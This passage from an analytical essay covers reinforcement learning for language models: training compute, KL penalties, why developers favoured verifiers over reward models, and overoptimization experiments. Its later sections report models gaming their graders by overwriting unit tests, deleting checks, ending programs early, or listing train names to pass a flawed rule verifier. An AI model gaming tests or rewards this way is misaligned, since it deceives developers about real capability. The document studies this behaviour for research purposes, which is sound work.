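Other developers soon scaled training beyond early runs such as R1-Zero. When OpenAI presented o3, the successor to o1, it showed a chart of scores on AIME, a mathematics competition, against training compute. The final o3 had ten times the compute of the final o1, but the presenters did not explain what the compute axis included. Epoch AI infers that it covered only reinforcement learning, because an early version of o1 scored about 25% with a ten-thousandth of o3's compute, which would be very unlikely if the axis included pretraining. The inference seems sound, but it gives only the ratio of o3's reinforcement learning compute to o1's, and both amounts remain unknown.

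OpenAI released o3 four months after o1. Epoch calculated in 2025 that if developers kept increasing reinforcement learning compute tenfold every few months, it could match the compute of the largest training runs within about a year. Its growth would then have to slow to about fourfold a year, the rate for training compute as a whole. Epoch used its old figure for R1 as a guide to how much compute reasoning training used at the time. If o1 resembled R1, the corrected figure makes the starting point 10 to 100 times lower and delays the catch-up by roughly three to ten months.

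Statements from other companies also suggest a small start and rapid growth. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote that developers could make huge gains by spending $1 million instead of $0.1 million on the reinforcement learning stage, and that they were working to reach hundreds of millions. (At $2 per GPU-hour, R1-Zero cost $202,000.) Six months later, in *Grok 4*, xAI (2025) described running reinforcement learning at the scale of pretraining on a cluster of 200,000 GPUs, with more than ten times the compute of its earlier efforts. If that is right, reinforcement learning went from using a few percent as much compute as pretraining to using roughly the same amount in half a year, though at different companies. The announcement did not include the numbers of responses or steps needed for a comparison with R1-Zero.

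In a controlled study, *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) spent over 400,000 GPU-hours comparing recipes for RLVR. They called the best one ScaleRL and ran it for 100,000 GPU-hours, about as many as R1-Zero used, on a model of only 8 billion parameters. The pass rate on held-out problems followed an S-shaped curve as compute grew and levelled off towards a ceiling, so even with a verifier, each extra GPU-hour eventually adds less reward. The curve shows the verifier's score, which could come from better solutions or from exploits.

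Training against a verifier can be short, as it was for Phi-4-reasoning, a 14-billion-parameter model from Microsoft. Its reinforcement learning lasted about 90 steps, each with 64 problems and 8 responses per problem. That makes about 46,000 responses, less than a fifth of InstructGPT's total. Epoch estimates that this took about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations, under 0.01% of pretraining compute, assuming an average of 10,000 tokens per response. The model still did well on reasoning benchmarks.

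Phi-4-reasoning could do so because Microsoft had first fine-tuned it on reasoning written by OpenAI's o3-mini. Nvidia likewise fine-tuned Llama-Nemotron Ultra on R1's responses before its reinforcement learning stage. Such models can inherit skills, and perhaps bad habits, from another model's much longer run, in which case their own step counts understate the pressure behind their behavior. This limits the use of Phi-4-reasoning as a test case, because if it cheated on tests after 90 steps, the cause could be the verifier, the teacher model, or both.

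The table lists the runs with the most published detail. "Est." marks values that Epoch estimated or that follow from the assumptions above, and a dash marks a value missing from the sources used here.

| Run | Grader | Sampling rounds / updates | Responses | KL coefficient | Compute | Share of pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, 175B (2022) | Reward model | 500 / 4,000 | 256,000 | 0.02 | 60 petaflop/s-days, including text prediction | 1.6%; 0.3% without text prediction (est.) |
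| Llama 2 chat (2023) | Reward models | 200–400 / 1,600–3,200 | 102,000–205,000 | 0.005–0.01 | – | – |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero (2025) | Verifiers | 650 / 10,400 | 5.3 million | 0.001, with a new reference every 400 updates | 101,000 H800-hours; 2–7 × 10²² operations (est.) | 3.8% of GPU-hours; 0.6–2.4% of operations (est.) |
| DeepSeek-R1, last stage (2025) | Verifiers, plus reward models in the last 400 updates | 106 (est.) / 1,700 | 870,000 (est.) | 0.001 (est.) | Part of 41,000 H800-hours | Under 1.5% of GPU-hours |
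| Phi-4-reasoning (2025) | Verifier | 90 / – | 46,000 | – | 4 × 10¹⁹ operations (est.) | Under 0.01% (est.) |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra (2025) | Verifier | – | – | – | 140,000 H100-hours; 10²³ operations (est.) | Under 1% (est.) |

The last column depends heavily on the base model. Nvidia used more GPU-hours for Llama-Nemotron Ultra's reinforcement learning than DeepSeek used for R1-Zero's, but Nvidia started from Llama 3.1 405B, whose pretraining took more than ten times as many operations as that of V3, R1-Zero's base model.

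Every figure in the table describes a final run, which developers start only after a great deal of other work. Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their research spending when they went public in January 2026. From those documents, Denain and Wu estimated that final training runs took 23% of research compute at MiniMax and 12% at Z.ai, close to an earlier estimate of 10% for OpenAI in 2024. The rest includes pretraining experiments and data generation, so it doesn't measure how much reinforcement learning went unreported. But a team that tries several recipes and keeps the one with the best benchmark score is also selecting for that score, and the final run's step count doesn't include that selection.

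### How a moving reference model lets drift grow

The RLVR coefficient in the table, 0.001, is a twentieth of InstructGPT's 0.02, which suggests a much weaker KL penalty, but the comparison is uncertain because the two runs measured reward on different scales. RLHF teams also differed in how strong a penalty they used. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai and colleagues (2022) trained Anthropic's early assistant with a coefficient of 0.001 and thought that even this might be unnecessary.

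More unusually, R1-Zero's training replaced the reference model every 400 steps, which reset the drift measured by the penalty to zero. Suppose training triples the probability of some rare habit in each stretch of 400 steps. For a response that shows the habit, the measured drift then never exceeds ln 3, or 1.1 nats. After ten stretches, the habit is 59,000 times as common as at the start, and the drift measured against a fixed reference model would be 11 nats.

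The exact solution for the penalized objective in RLHF shows how far this can go. If the policy settled completely before each replacement, the first stretch would end with probabilities proportional to π₀(y)e^(r(y)/β), where π₀ is the starting policy. That result becomes the new reference, so the second stretch multiplies it by e^(r(y)/β) again. After m stretches,

$$\pi_m(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{m\,r(y)/\beta}$$

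This is the same policy that training with a fixed reference would give at a coefficient of β/m. R1-Zero's 10,400 steps make 26 stretches of 400 steps, so m is 26 and the coefficient of 0.001 would become about 0.00004. The real effect was probably smaller, since 400 steps may be too few for the policy to settle and the solution for GRPO is different. Still, a penalty of this kind limits how fast the policy moves but sets no fixed limit on where it ends up.

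DeepSeek wanted the policy to be free to move away from its initial reference. Guo and colleagues explain that the policy can move far from it over thousands of steps, and that they updated the reference to balance exploration against stability. They preferred GRPO's form of the penalty for a similar reason. PPO's deductions from the reward add up over a long response, which can discourage the long reasoning that DeepSeek hoped the policy would develop.

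### Why many developers dropped the penalty

Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, of his course on post-training, traces the penalty's decline from its first use in RLHF on language models. In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues chose a target for the KL and let a controller adjust the coefficient after each step t:

$$\beta_{t+1} = \beta_t\,(1 + 0.1\,e_t), \qquad e_t = \mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{KL}_t - \mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}}}{\mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}}},\,-0.2,\,0.2\right)$$

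The clip function keeps e_t between −0.2 and 0.2. The coefficient rose by up to 2% per step if the policy had drifted too far, and fell if it had drifted too little. This let the team set the amount of drift in advance and compare runs at the same KL. Later developers mostly chose a small constant coefficient, which sets how strongly drift is penalized but lets the amount of drift vary. Many RLVR recipes then removed the penalty.

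In *Q&A 3*, Lambert lists Open-Reasoner-Zero, Mistral's Magistral and Skywork OR-1 among the 2025 recipes that set the coefficient of the KL penalty to zero. DeepSeek-R1 is the main exception on his list. DAPO, another open recipe from 2025, removed the penalty so that long chains of reasoning could explore more freely. Z.ai removed it for GLM-5, a 2026 model, to speed up improvement. Moonshot AI's report on Kimi K3, also from 2026, describes a reinforcement learning recipe with no KL penalty and no reference model.

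In InstructGPT, raising the penalty's coefficient considerably lowered the reward on held-out prompts and still did not restore performance on two of the public benchmarks, so Ouyang and colleagues mixed in pretraining text. For TMax, a 2026 recipe for training models to work in a computer terminal, Lambert and his coauthors found that a small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and they set the coefficient to zero.

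But the usual justification is that a verifier checks each new answer, however unusual, so developers have less need to keep the policy near its starting point than they did with a reward model. Lambert agrees, and adds that in his work on Tülu 3, models learned mathematics from verifiable rewards without getting worse at unrelated tasks.

The argument is convincing for problems where a correct answer is hard to fake. It's weaker for code, where a lookup table can pass the tests, but a small penalty would have offered little protection there either. At a coefficient of 0.001, if a model came to always use an exploit that initially had a probability of one in a million, the penalty would reduce a reward of 1 by only 0.014. Removing a very small penalty therefore probably explains little of the hacking in reasoning models. A large penalty might have reduced the hacking, but it would also have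 limited the improvement developers wanted.

Removing the KL penalty doesn't necessarily make the policy drift without limit. Lambert shows an open GRPO run on OLMo-2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, with the penalty coefficient set to zero. Over about a million responses, the verifier's reward climbed while the KL from the starting model rose and then fluctuated. He also cites Shenfeld and colleagues, who found that reinforcement learning tends to reach solutions close to the original policy even without a penalty, because it trains on the policy's own responses. This tendency applies among policies that solve the task equally well, so it doesn't protect against an exploit that is the only reachable way to raise the reward.

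### What tool use brought back

By 2026 developers were again adding limits to reinforcement learning, this time because the policy that writes a response may differ from the policy that learns from it. Models now train on tasks in which they run commands, read the output and act again, often for more than 20 turns, and training systems commonly update the policy before all of these long attempts finish. The policies can also differ because one piece of software writes the responses and another computes the updates, and the two can assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. According to Lambert, this mismatch between policies now causes more trouble than drift from the initial model. In TMax, training became less stable beyond 10 turns, while runs with fewer than 5 turns did not have this problem.

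PPO's band on the probability ratio works poorly with this mismatch. If the sampling software gives a token a probability of 0.0001 and the training software gives it 0.0003, the ratio is 3, far outside a band of 0.8 to 1.2, although the probabilities differ by only 0.0002. If another token's probability falls from 0.90 to 0.75, the ratio is 0.83, which is within the band, although the difference is 0.15.

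DPPO, a 2026 method that Lambert describes, directly estimates the difference between the two policies and excludes tokens from the update where that difference is too large. GLM-5 and Kimi K3 use their own rules to exclude tokens whose sampling and training probabilities differ too much. These rules keep each update close to the policy that produced the data, but they don't penalize distance from the model at the start of the run, so an exploit that grows slowly enough can spread without triggering them.

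## Why developers scaled training on automated rewards

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero against verifiers for 10,400 steps but used preference rewards for only the last 400 steps of R1's training. Developers may train longer against verifiers because verifiers are cheap to run, because they stay reliable during long training, or because training on them improves the abilities that benchmarks measure. If developers chose them for their reliability, the amount of optimization pressure is tied to the type of grader, which makes it harder to tell which of the two causes reward hacking.

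### The price of a judgment

In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert puts the price of one human preference label in 2026 at about $1 or more, and sometimes above $10. R1-Zero's policy wrote 5.3 million responses, so paying people $1 to judge each one would have cost $5.3 million. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the preprint of the article by Guo and colleagues, reports that the GPU time for the whole run cost $202,000, so human judgment would have cost 26 times as much as the computing.

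Human raters would also have been too slow. The run completed 650 rounds of sampling in 198 hours, or one round of 8,192 responses about every 18 minutes. If a rater needed five minutes to check a long solution, about 2,200 raters would have had to work around the clock to keep pace.

RLHF teams pay people only for the comparisons that train the reward model, which then scores new responses for little more than the cost of running a neural network. DeepSeek trained its helpfulness reward model on 66,000 comparisons. At $1 each, that many human comparisons would have cost $66,000, a third of R1-Zero's GPU bill. If a reward model stayed accurate, a developer could buy the labels once and train indefinitely.

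As training proceeds, the policy moves away from the responses that people labeled. Lambert explains that preference data works best when the responses come from the current family of models, so a team has to keep buying labels. He describes a small vendor contract that cost about $500,000 over six weeks, with weekly deliveries and much of the early data discarded. Meta collected the preference data for Llama 2 in 14 stages. At one stage a week, that would take more than three months, whereas R1-Zero finished training in just over eight days. Fresh labels for a reward model might therefore cost two or three times as much as R1-Zero's computing, and the wait for them could be the bigger obstacle. More labels also bring diminishing returns, if the bound that Aouad and colleagues derived is a fair guide.

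Verifiers also take work to build. A math problem needs a stored answer, which textbooks and competitions often provide. For code, DeepSeek gathered 5,151 problems from Codeforces and 2,504 from AtCoder, two contest sites that don't publish their test cases, so it had an earlier model write programs that generated candidate tests. As *DeepSeek-R1* describes, the team then ran correct submissions to remove invalid tests, and kept sets of tests that exposed the flaws in incorrect submissions. This took little effort because contest organizers had already written the problems and thousands of programmers had already attempted them.

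The time a verifier took to run affected how much DeepSeek used it. Guo and colleagues say they did not apply large-scale reinforcement learning extensively to software engineering because evaluating each attempt took too long. On SWE-bench Verified, which asks models to fix real bugs, R1 scored 49.2%, against 42.0% for DeepSeek-V3. The gain was larger on competition problems, whose tests run quickly. R1's Codeforces rating was 2,029, against 1,134 for DeepSeek-V3.

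### AI feedback as a test of the price explanation

Price alone does not explain which graders developers used for long runs, because AI feedback is also cheap and did not receive runs comparable to R1-Zero's in 2022 or 2023. Anthropic introduced it in 2022 with Constitutional AI, in which a language model compares two responses against a principle from a written list and picks the better one. Lambert puts the cost of such a judgment in 2026 at less than a cent, under a hundredth of the price of a human label. At a cent each, judging all of R1-Zero's responses would cost $53,000, about a quarter of the GPU bill. A developer could also have the AI judge score every response directly, which would avoid buying new labels as the policy changed.

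That is evidence that price alone is not enough to explain the timing, but it is weaker than it looks. The one-cent figure is a 2026 price. Lambert also considers models of the Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 generation too unreliable to supervise training data, and dates dependable AI judges to GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. The models being trained may have been too weak as well. In *The Rise of Reasoning Models*, a lecture from his course, Lambert cites several sources suggesting that reinforcement learning for reasoning became viable only with base models from about 2024, and adds that the software and recipes had matured by then. The same limits applied to training with verifiers. Unit tests were cheap in 2022, and researchers had tried the main ideas behind RLVR before o1, but no rush to scale them followed. So while models were weak, a low price did not lead to long training runs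 with either grader.

R1 is a better test, because by then DeepSeek had a strong base model, a capable AI judge and the software for long training runs. It used DeepSeek-V3 to label the comparisons for its helpfulness reward model. V3 judged each pair four times, with the two responses in random order, and the team kept only pairs with a clear winner. The 66,000 pairs it kept required 264,000 judgments, which would have cost less than $2,640 at Lambert's price. Scoring another response during training required one pass through the reward model, which takes little compute compared with generating thousands of tokens of reasoning. DeepSeek still stopped using the preference reward after 400 steps, and the price of labels cannot have been the reason.

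Developers used AI judges for more reinforcement learning from late 2024 onwards, often with a *rubric*, a list of criteria for one particular prompt. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a prompt asks a museum curator for five obscure artifacts. Its rubric requires exactly five, each from a different culture and period, and also asks for clear and engaging writing. A judge can check the number of artifacts almost as reliably as a program could, but its assessment of the writing is less reliable. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* (Patel and AJ, 2025), an analysis from the industry newsletter SemiAnalysis, reports that Alibaba trained Qwen 3 in more than 20 domains with a mixture of rule-based rewards, judges that had a reference answer and judges that had none. The growing reliability of judges explains the timing better than their falling price, because they were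 already far cheaper than people.

### Which graders withstand long training

Practitioners were saying that reward models fail under prolonged training before reasoning models popularized the point. In August 2024, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, called the reward model "just a vibe check" in remarks reproduced on Simon Willison's Weblog (2024). He argued that a reward model gives high scores to the kinds of answers that raters tend to like, which is different from solving the problem. Developers could not run RLHF for long, he said, because the policy soon learned to game the reward model. He thought that reinforcement learning needed a reward like the final result of a game, which is very hard to define for summarizing an article or telling a joke.

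Karpathy drew on experience and intuition and gave no measurements. His remarks are more useful because he made them the month before OpenAI released o1-preview, so he was not explaining a choice after seeing it succeed. One of his examples of a task without an objective reward was rewriting Java code in Python, but a developer can at least run the same tests on both versions. Whether a task counts as checkable depends partly on how much work someone puts into the checks.

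DeepSeek gave two reasons for keeping neural reward models out of its reasoning training. Guo and colleagues had observed that policies hack these models during large-scale reinforcement learning, and retraining the models takes substantial computing and complicates the process. These reasons overlap because hacking causes some of the retraining, since a developer has to replace a reward model once the policy has learned to exploit it. A grader that fails often therefore takes a lot of computing to maintain, even if each of its judgments takes little.

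The preprint includes a plot of the hacking. As training against the helpfulness reward model continued, the reward rose while performance on Codeforces fell. DeepSeek had randomized the order of responses and matched the lengths of the winning and losing ones, which should have removed position and length bias from the labels. The plot is weaker evidence about human preferences, because DeepSeek built this reward model to judge the helpfulness of general answers, using comparisons that contained no reasoning questions. Some of the fall on Codeforces could therefore come from a trade-off between pleasing answers and good code, even if people preferred the new answers.

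DeepSeek acted on the plot, although it is unclear how much the plot proves. For tasks without a reliable reward, Guo and colleagues relied on supervised data from human annotators and ran reinforcement learning for only hundreds of steps. They concluded that progress in reasoning depended on hard questions, a reliable verifier and enough computing power. They called scaling to tasks without such a verifier an open challenge. This is the most direct evidence that a developer based how long it trained on how robust it thought the grader was.

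### What the extra training bought

Robustness makes a long run possible, but a company also needs a reason to pay for one. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, published in January 2025, Amodei wrote that reinforcement learning greatly improved performance on "objectively measurable tasks like math, coding competitions" and on similar reasoning. He argued that the first million dollars spent on this kind of training could still bring huge gains because companies had only just begun to scale it. Amodei runs a company that sells such models and was arguing for export controls at the time, but DeepSeek's results support him on this point. R1-Zero's $202,000 training run raised its score on the AIME mathematics competition from 15.6% to 77.9%.

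AIME scores a model the way R1-Zero's verifier did, by comparing its final answer with a stored one. Training therefore raised a score very close to the one that companies publish. Preference rewards can also raise published scores. During R1's last stage, which included them, its score rose from 62.1 to 87.6 on AlpacaEval 2.0 and from 75.6 to 92.3 on Arena-Hard, but only from 78.1% to 79.8% on AIME. AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard both use an AI judge to compare answers. DeepSeek had V3 label the training comparisons using Arena-Hard's prompt format, so some of the gain may come from learning to write answers that this kind of judge prefers.

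Developers who wanted only higher benchmark scores had reasons to use both graders, but gains from the verifier continued for much longer. R1-Zero's performance jumped again after step 8,200, when DeepSeek raised the limit on response length. By contrast, the team expected trouble from the preference reward after a few hundred steps.

The returns on all this training look less impressive when set against the compute. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, compared two ways of improving a reasoning model: training it for longer, or letting it write more before it answers, which is called *inference scaling*. He read the slopes from charts that OpenAI published for o1. On both charts the score rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of compute,

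$$\text{score} \approx a + b\,\log_{10} C$$

where C is the compute, a is a constant and b is the gain in percentage points from each tenfold increase. With 100 times as much inference compute, o1 went from about 20% to 80% on AIME, so b is about 30. With 100 times as much reinforcement learning, it went from about 33% to 66%, so b is about 16, roughly half. To match a given increase in inference, a developer must therefore square it. A 100-fold rise in inference compute is worth about a 10,000-fold rise in training compute, and a tenfold rise in training compute is worth only about three times as much inference.

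Two other comparisons support this. On OpenAI's chart for o3, the AIME score rises from about 26% to 88% as reinforcement learning increases 10,000-fold. o3 also used ten times o1's training compute and matched o1's scores with about a third of the tokens.

These are poor returns, yet Ord also explains why developers were happy to accept them. If reinforcement learning uses a share s of the compute that pretraining used, making it ten times larger multiplies the total training compute by

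$$\frac{1+10s}{1+s}$$

At s = 0.01, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute raises the total by only 9%. To get the same improvement without it, the developer would have to make every user's answer about three times as long, at three times the cost. At s = 1, the same tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Scaling reinforcement learning was a good deal because it started from so little compute. Ord expected that advantage to end once reinforcement learning used as much compute as pretraining, a point xAI said it had reached with Grok 4.

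Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls fast, and that the data on scaling reinforcement learning is thin. The data is indeed thin, since Ord's training curves come from one company and from versions of one competition, and he acknowledges that, to his knowledge, OpenAI has not published such curves for other benchmarks. Epoch AI's earlier analysis of reasoning models also raised the possibility that better data and algorithms had caused most of the progress. If so, compute alone would have contributed even less than Ord estimated, but developers would have other ways to keep improving their models.

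Responses grew steadily longer during R1-Zero's training, which may also partly explain the small gains from added compute. If length rises in proportion to the number of steps, total compute rises with the square of that number, so 100 times the compute allows only ten times the steps. A score that rises with the logarithm of steps would then rise half as fast with the logarithm of compute. A policy finds reward hacks by sampling responses, so its chances to find them can also grow more slowly than training compute.

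### When good verifiers became expensive

The early verifiers relied on problems that people had already written and solved. Epoch AI warned in 2025 that the supply of suitable problems was limited, and that developers might have to run many experiments to learn which problems and graders worked. Even a small set could take a lot of preparation. Patel and AJ note that Alibaba used fewer than 4,000 question-answer pairs for the reasoning stage of Qwen 3, but each had to be new to the model and as hard as possible while still within its ability. AI companies were also recruiting people with doctorates to write questions, answers and rubrics.

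Training models to use tools added the cost of *environments*, the simulated settings in which a model acts and receives feedback. A coding environment might contain a set of files, a terminal and hidden tests. It has to respond quickly, survive crashes during tasks that can last hours, stop the model from escaping and, ideally, offer it no way to cheat. Patel and AJ describe this as very difficult engineering, since heavy use of unit tests teaches models to pass the tests and not necessarily to write good code. Anthropic, they report, reduced reward hacking in its Claude 4 models by improving environments, clarifying the reward signals and monitoring for exploits, so its spending went toward better grading as well as more of it.

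Lambert, who helped build the open reasoning model Olmo 3, reports that the GPUs computing its updates sat idle about 75% of the time, waiting for the system to generate long responses of varying length. The system used 5 to 14 times as much compute to generate responses as to learn from them.

The more often a developer reuses custom work, the less it erodes the price advantage of automated grading. Suppose a specialist spends four hours, at $100 an hour, writing one problem and a careful set of tests. If the policy attempts the problem 26 times, as R1-Zero did on average with its questions, the grader costs about $15 per response, more than many human labels. Bringing this down to $1 would take 400 attempts. But reuse also gives the policy more chances to find a flaw in the tests. If one attempt in a thousand finds a flaw, the chance of finding it at least once rises from 2.6% over 26 attempts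 to 33% over 400. Human judgment of such tasks would also be expensive, since a rater might need an hour to follow a long terminal session.

The wages in this example are invented, but the direction of change is clear enough. By mid-2025 companies were paying for specialists and engineering to get verifiers that models could not easily game, even though AI feedback was available for less than a cent. Price still affected some details, such as DeepSeek's delay in training on slow software tasks, but the prospect of a long training run that kept producing gains better explains why companies preferred verifiers.

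### How these choices affect the evidence on hacking

Developers applied the most optimization pressure to the graders they expected to withstand it. This makes it hard to judge the effect of pressure by comparing graders under high and low pressure, because the two groups differed from the start. A hospital would have a similar problem if it gave high doses of a drug only to patients who seemed likely to tolerate it, then compared them with its low-dose patients.

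The total number of exploits in each run cannot show which grader is easier to game, because the runs differ in size. Suppose 10 responses in a million exploit a reward model and 1 in a million exploits a verifier. Before training made these exploits any more common, the policy would exploit the reward model about 2.6 times in a run of 256,000 responses, like InstructGPT's, and the verifier about 5.3 times in a run of 5.3 million, like R1-Zero's. The verifier would have the higher total despite being ten times harder to game, and it would also have the higher total if it were easier to game.

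Early stopping makes the comparison even harder. Meta and DeepSeek both kept their preference training short, and a model released after such a run may show few hacks because its developers stopped before hacks became common. Its good behavior is weak evidence of how reliable the same reward model would have been over 10,000 steps.

This selection strengthens the case for pressure only if developers judged the graders' robustness correctly. If they did, and long runs on the most robust graders still produced conspicuous hacking, the length of the runs seems the likelier cause. But the developers' confidence rested largely on problems with a single checkable answer, where cheating is hard, and they extended it to unit tests, which a lookup table can sometimes satisfy. If they overrated the tests, the grader could still be the cause.

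Some differences in optimization pressure had nothing to do with how robust the grader was. DeepSeek limited reinforcement learning on software engineering tasks because the evaluations were slow, and it planned to fix this by running them asynchronously. When a faster system lets a developer train longer on the same tests, the pressure rises even if the developer has not reassessed the grader. Developers usually changed the base model, the tasks and the tests at the same time, so isolating the effect of pressure requires holding the grader fixed and training past the point where a developer would normally stop.

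## Experiments that raise the pressure on a fixed grader

Researchers can separate the effect of optimization pressure from the effect of the grader's type by keeping one grader fixed, training for longer or selecting from more samples, and tracking true quality throughout. Tracking true quality is expensive because people would have to judge responses from many points in each run, and the differences are often small. Gao and colleagues avoided this cost in 2022 by using a large reward model in place of people, and found that quality rises and then slowly falls as pressure increases. Most comparable experiments on verifiers date from 2026, and their results conflict.

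### The curve under a reward model

Gao and colleagues used the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT as their standard of quality and called it the *gold* model. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the response with the higher gold score as the winner. They held back a tenth of the pairs for testing and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using either best-of-n sampling or PPO without a KL penalty, and measured the results with the gold model.

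Under both methods the gold score rose, peaked and fell. Two simple formulas in d = √KL fitted the curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

R is the average gold score, on a scale where the starting policy scores zero and gold scores have a variance of 1. The constants α and β come from fitting the curves, and this β is not the coefficient of the KL penalty. Roughly, α determines how fast quality rises at first, and β determines how strongly further optimization counteracts that rise.

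To see what the second formula implies, take α = 1 and β = 0.3, which are illustrative values. The slope of the curve is α − β ln d − β, and it reaches zero at

$$d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1} = e^{2.33} \approx 10.3$$

At this point, the KL is about 106 nats and the gold score is βd\*, or 3.1. Stopping moderately early or late loses little of this gain. KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps in these runs, so d grew roughly in proportion to the steps. A run k times the best length therefore keeps a fraction k(1 − ln k) of the peak gain. This fraction is 85% at half the best length, 89% at 1.5 times, and 61% at twice, and it falls to zero at about 2.7 times.

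Gao and colleagues proposed the best-of-n formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000. They then extended the experiment to n = 60,000, and the formula predicted the new gold scores well. The formula for reinforcement learning can't be right near the start of a run, because its slope is infinite at d = 0.

Larger reward models withstood more optimization. For reinforcement learning, a single value of α worked for every size of reward model, while β fell smoothly as the size increased. Even a small fall in β moves the peak a long way, because β appears in an exponent in the formula for the peak's location. In the example, lowering β from 0.3 to 0.25 moves the peak from 106 to 403 nats and raises the best gold score from 3.1 to 5.0.

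More preference data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, reward models of every size did barely better than chance. Training on the same comparisons four times did not improve the gold score, whereas training once on four times as many comparisons improved it substantially. This suggests that the proxies needed more information about the gold model's preferences rather than more training on the same data.

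The larger policy started with a higher gold score and gained less from training, but it overoptimized by about the same amount as the smaller one. This is evidence against the idea that a more capable policy automatically exploits a reward model more. However, Gao and colleagues compared only two sizes and considered both policies too weak to manipulate a grader deliberately. They warned that stronger policies might do so, perhaps with abrupt changes that would break the trends.

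A KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early. At a given KL, penalized runs had higher proxy scores than unpenalized ones but no higher gold scores. PPO's own limit on each update seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty, and Gao and colleagues could not explain why.

Their formula also gives a rough estimate of how much fresh labels help. If a developer splits a run of total distance d into k equal stretches and trains a new reward model before each one, the final gold score rises by βd ln k, provided α and β stay the same throughout. With the illustrative constants, four stretches covering the same total distance would add 4.3 to the peak score of 3.1. Gao and colleagues derived this result without testing it, and expected it to fail if the stretches became too short.

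Using a gold model leaves out reward hacking that exploits human raters' errors. The gold model was trained on human ratings, so if the raters overvalued flattery, it probably does too, and more flattery would register as an improvement. The curves therefore measure how a proxy departs from its training labels, and it could depart from what people want earlier than they show.

### Preference training without a separate reward model

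The usual explanation for the decline is that the policy starts to write text unlike anything in the reward model's training data. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, studied training methods in which no separate reward model ever scores new text. The best known is *direct preference optimization*, or DPO. It uses the exact solution of the penalized objective in RLHF, which expresses a response's reward as β ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) plus a constant, where β is again the KL coefficient. DPO puts this expression into the Bradley-Terry loss and trains the policy directly on human comparisons:

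$$\text{loss} = -\ln \sigma\!\left(\beta \ln\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)} - \beta \ln\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\right)$$

Here y_w is the response the rater preferred, and y_l is the other one. The policy never samples new responses during training. A smaller β lets the policy move further from the reference model.

Rafailov and colleagues trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. They used DPO and two methods with different loss functions, IPO and SLiC, each with seven values of β. GPT-4 judged whether each model's summary was better than the one in the dataset. For all three methods, the model's win rate rose and then fell as the KL budget increased. When the constraint was weak, most of the 6.9-billion-parameter models did best after a quarter of one pass through the data, and got worse as their KL continued to grow.

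Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL. A quadratic in √KL fitted about as well as their formula, so the rise and fall in win rate is better established than the exact formula. Penalizing length changed the curve but did not prevent the decline, which means padding was not the only problem.

The smallest model deteriorated almost immediately, while the largest was more resistant and, with IPO, showed little or no decline. The benefit of size may come from a better reward model, as in Gao and colleagues' experiment, because in DPO one network serves as both the policy and the implicit reward model, so enlarging it enlarges both. This could explain the apparent conflict with the earlier result on policy size.

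GPT-4 is an imperfect substitute for human judges, but the result shows that overoptimization can happen when a policy fits a fixed set of comparisons too closely, even if it never discovers exploits by sampling.

### Verifiers with flaws that nobody planted

For a pass/fail verifier, the exact solutions predict no such decline on any one prompt, because exploits remain a constant share of passing responses. Longer training would produce more exploits only because more responses pass.

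In 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported that a reasoning model learned to cheat on its tests during reinforcement learning on coding tasks. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) cites their work among reports of models that overwrote unit tests, deleted checks or ended programs early to get a passing score. Ending a program early works the same way regardless of the task, so a policy that learns it on one problem can use it on any other problem with the same test software. But Baker and colleagues were studying how to monitor a model's reasoning, and their report does not isolate the effect of a longer run.

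Helff and colleagues came closer to doing that. Each of their tasks describes some trains and their cars, and labels each train eastbound or westbound. The model has to find a rule that explains the labels, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". The verifier applies the rule to the listed trains and checks only that each gets the right label, so a response can pass by listing the eastbound trains by name. This is an ordinary way to check such tasks, since a correct rule can take many forms, so Helff and colleagues did not have to plant the flaw.

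To detect these lists, they renamed all the trains and cars and applied the model's answer to the renamed task. A genuine rule still works, because red cars are still red, but a list of old names fails. They then trained two copies of Olmo-3-7B, an open model, for about 500 steps each, one with rewards from the ordinary verifier and the other with rewards from the version that renames the trains.

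Under the ordinary verifier, the scores on the original and renamed tasks rose together until about step 250, then separated sharply as the reward kept rising and the score on renamed tasks levelled off. By the end the gap was about 3.5 points out of a possible 10. With a better verifier, the gap stayed near zero over the same number of steps. These results are good evidence both that the grader matters and that a longer run can produce hacking with a fixed verifier, since a developer who had stopped at step 250 would have seen little wrong. Helff and colleagues describe only one run with each verifier, so another attempt might reach the turning point much earlier or later, or not at all. True quality levelled off but did not fall, so the policy was hacking the reward without overoptimization in the strict sense.

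Two released models offer a rougher comparison. Olmo-3 32B produced no such lists on 1,000 tasks, while Olmo-3.1 32B, which had the same kind of training for longer, produced 13. That difference is unlikely to be due to chance. But accuracy on the easiest quarter of the tasks fell from 99% to 81%, so the longer training changed more than this one behavior.

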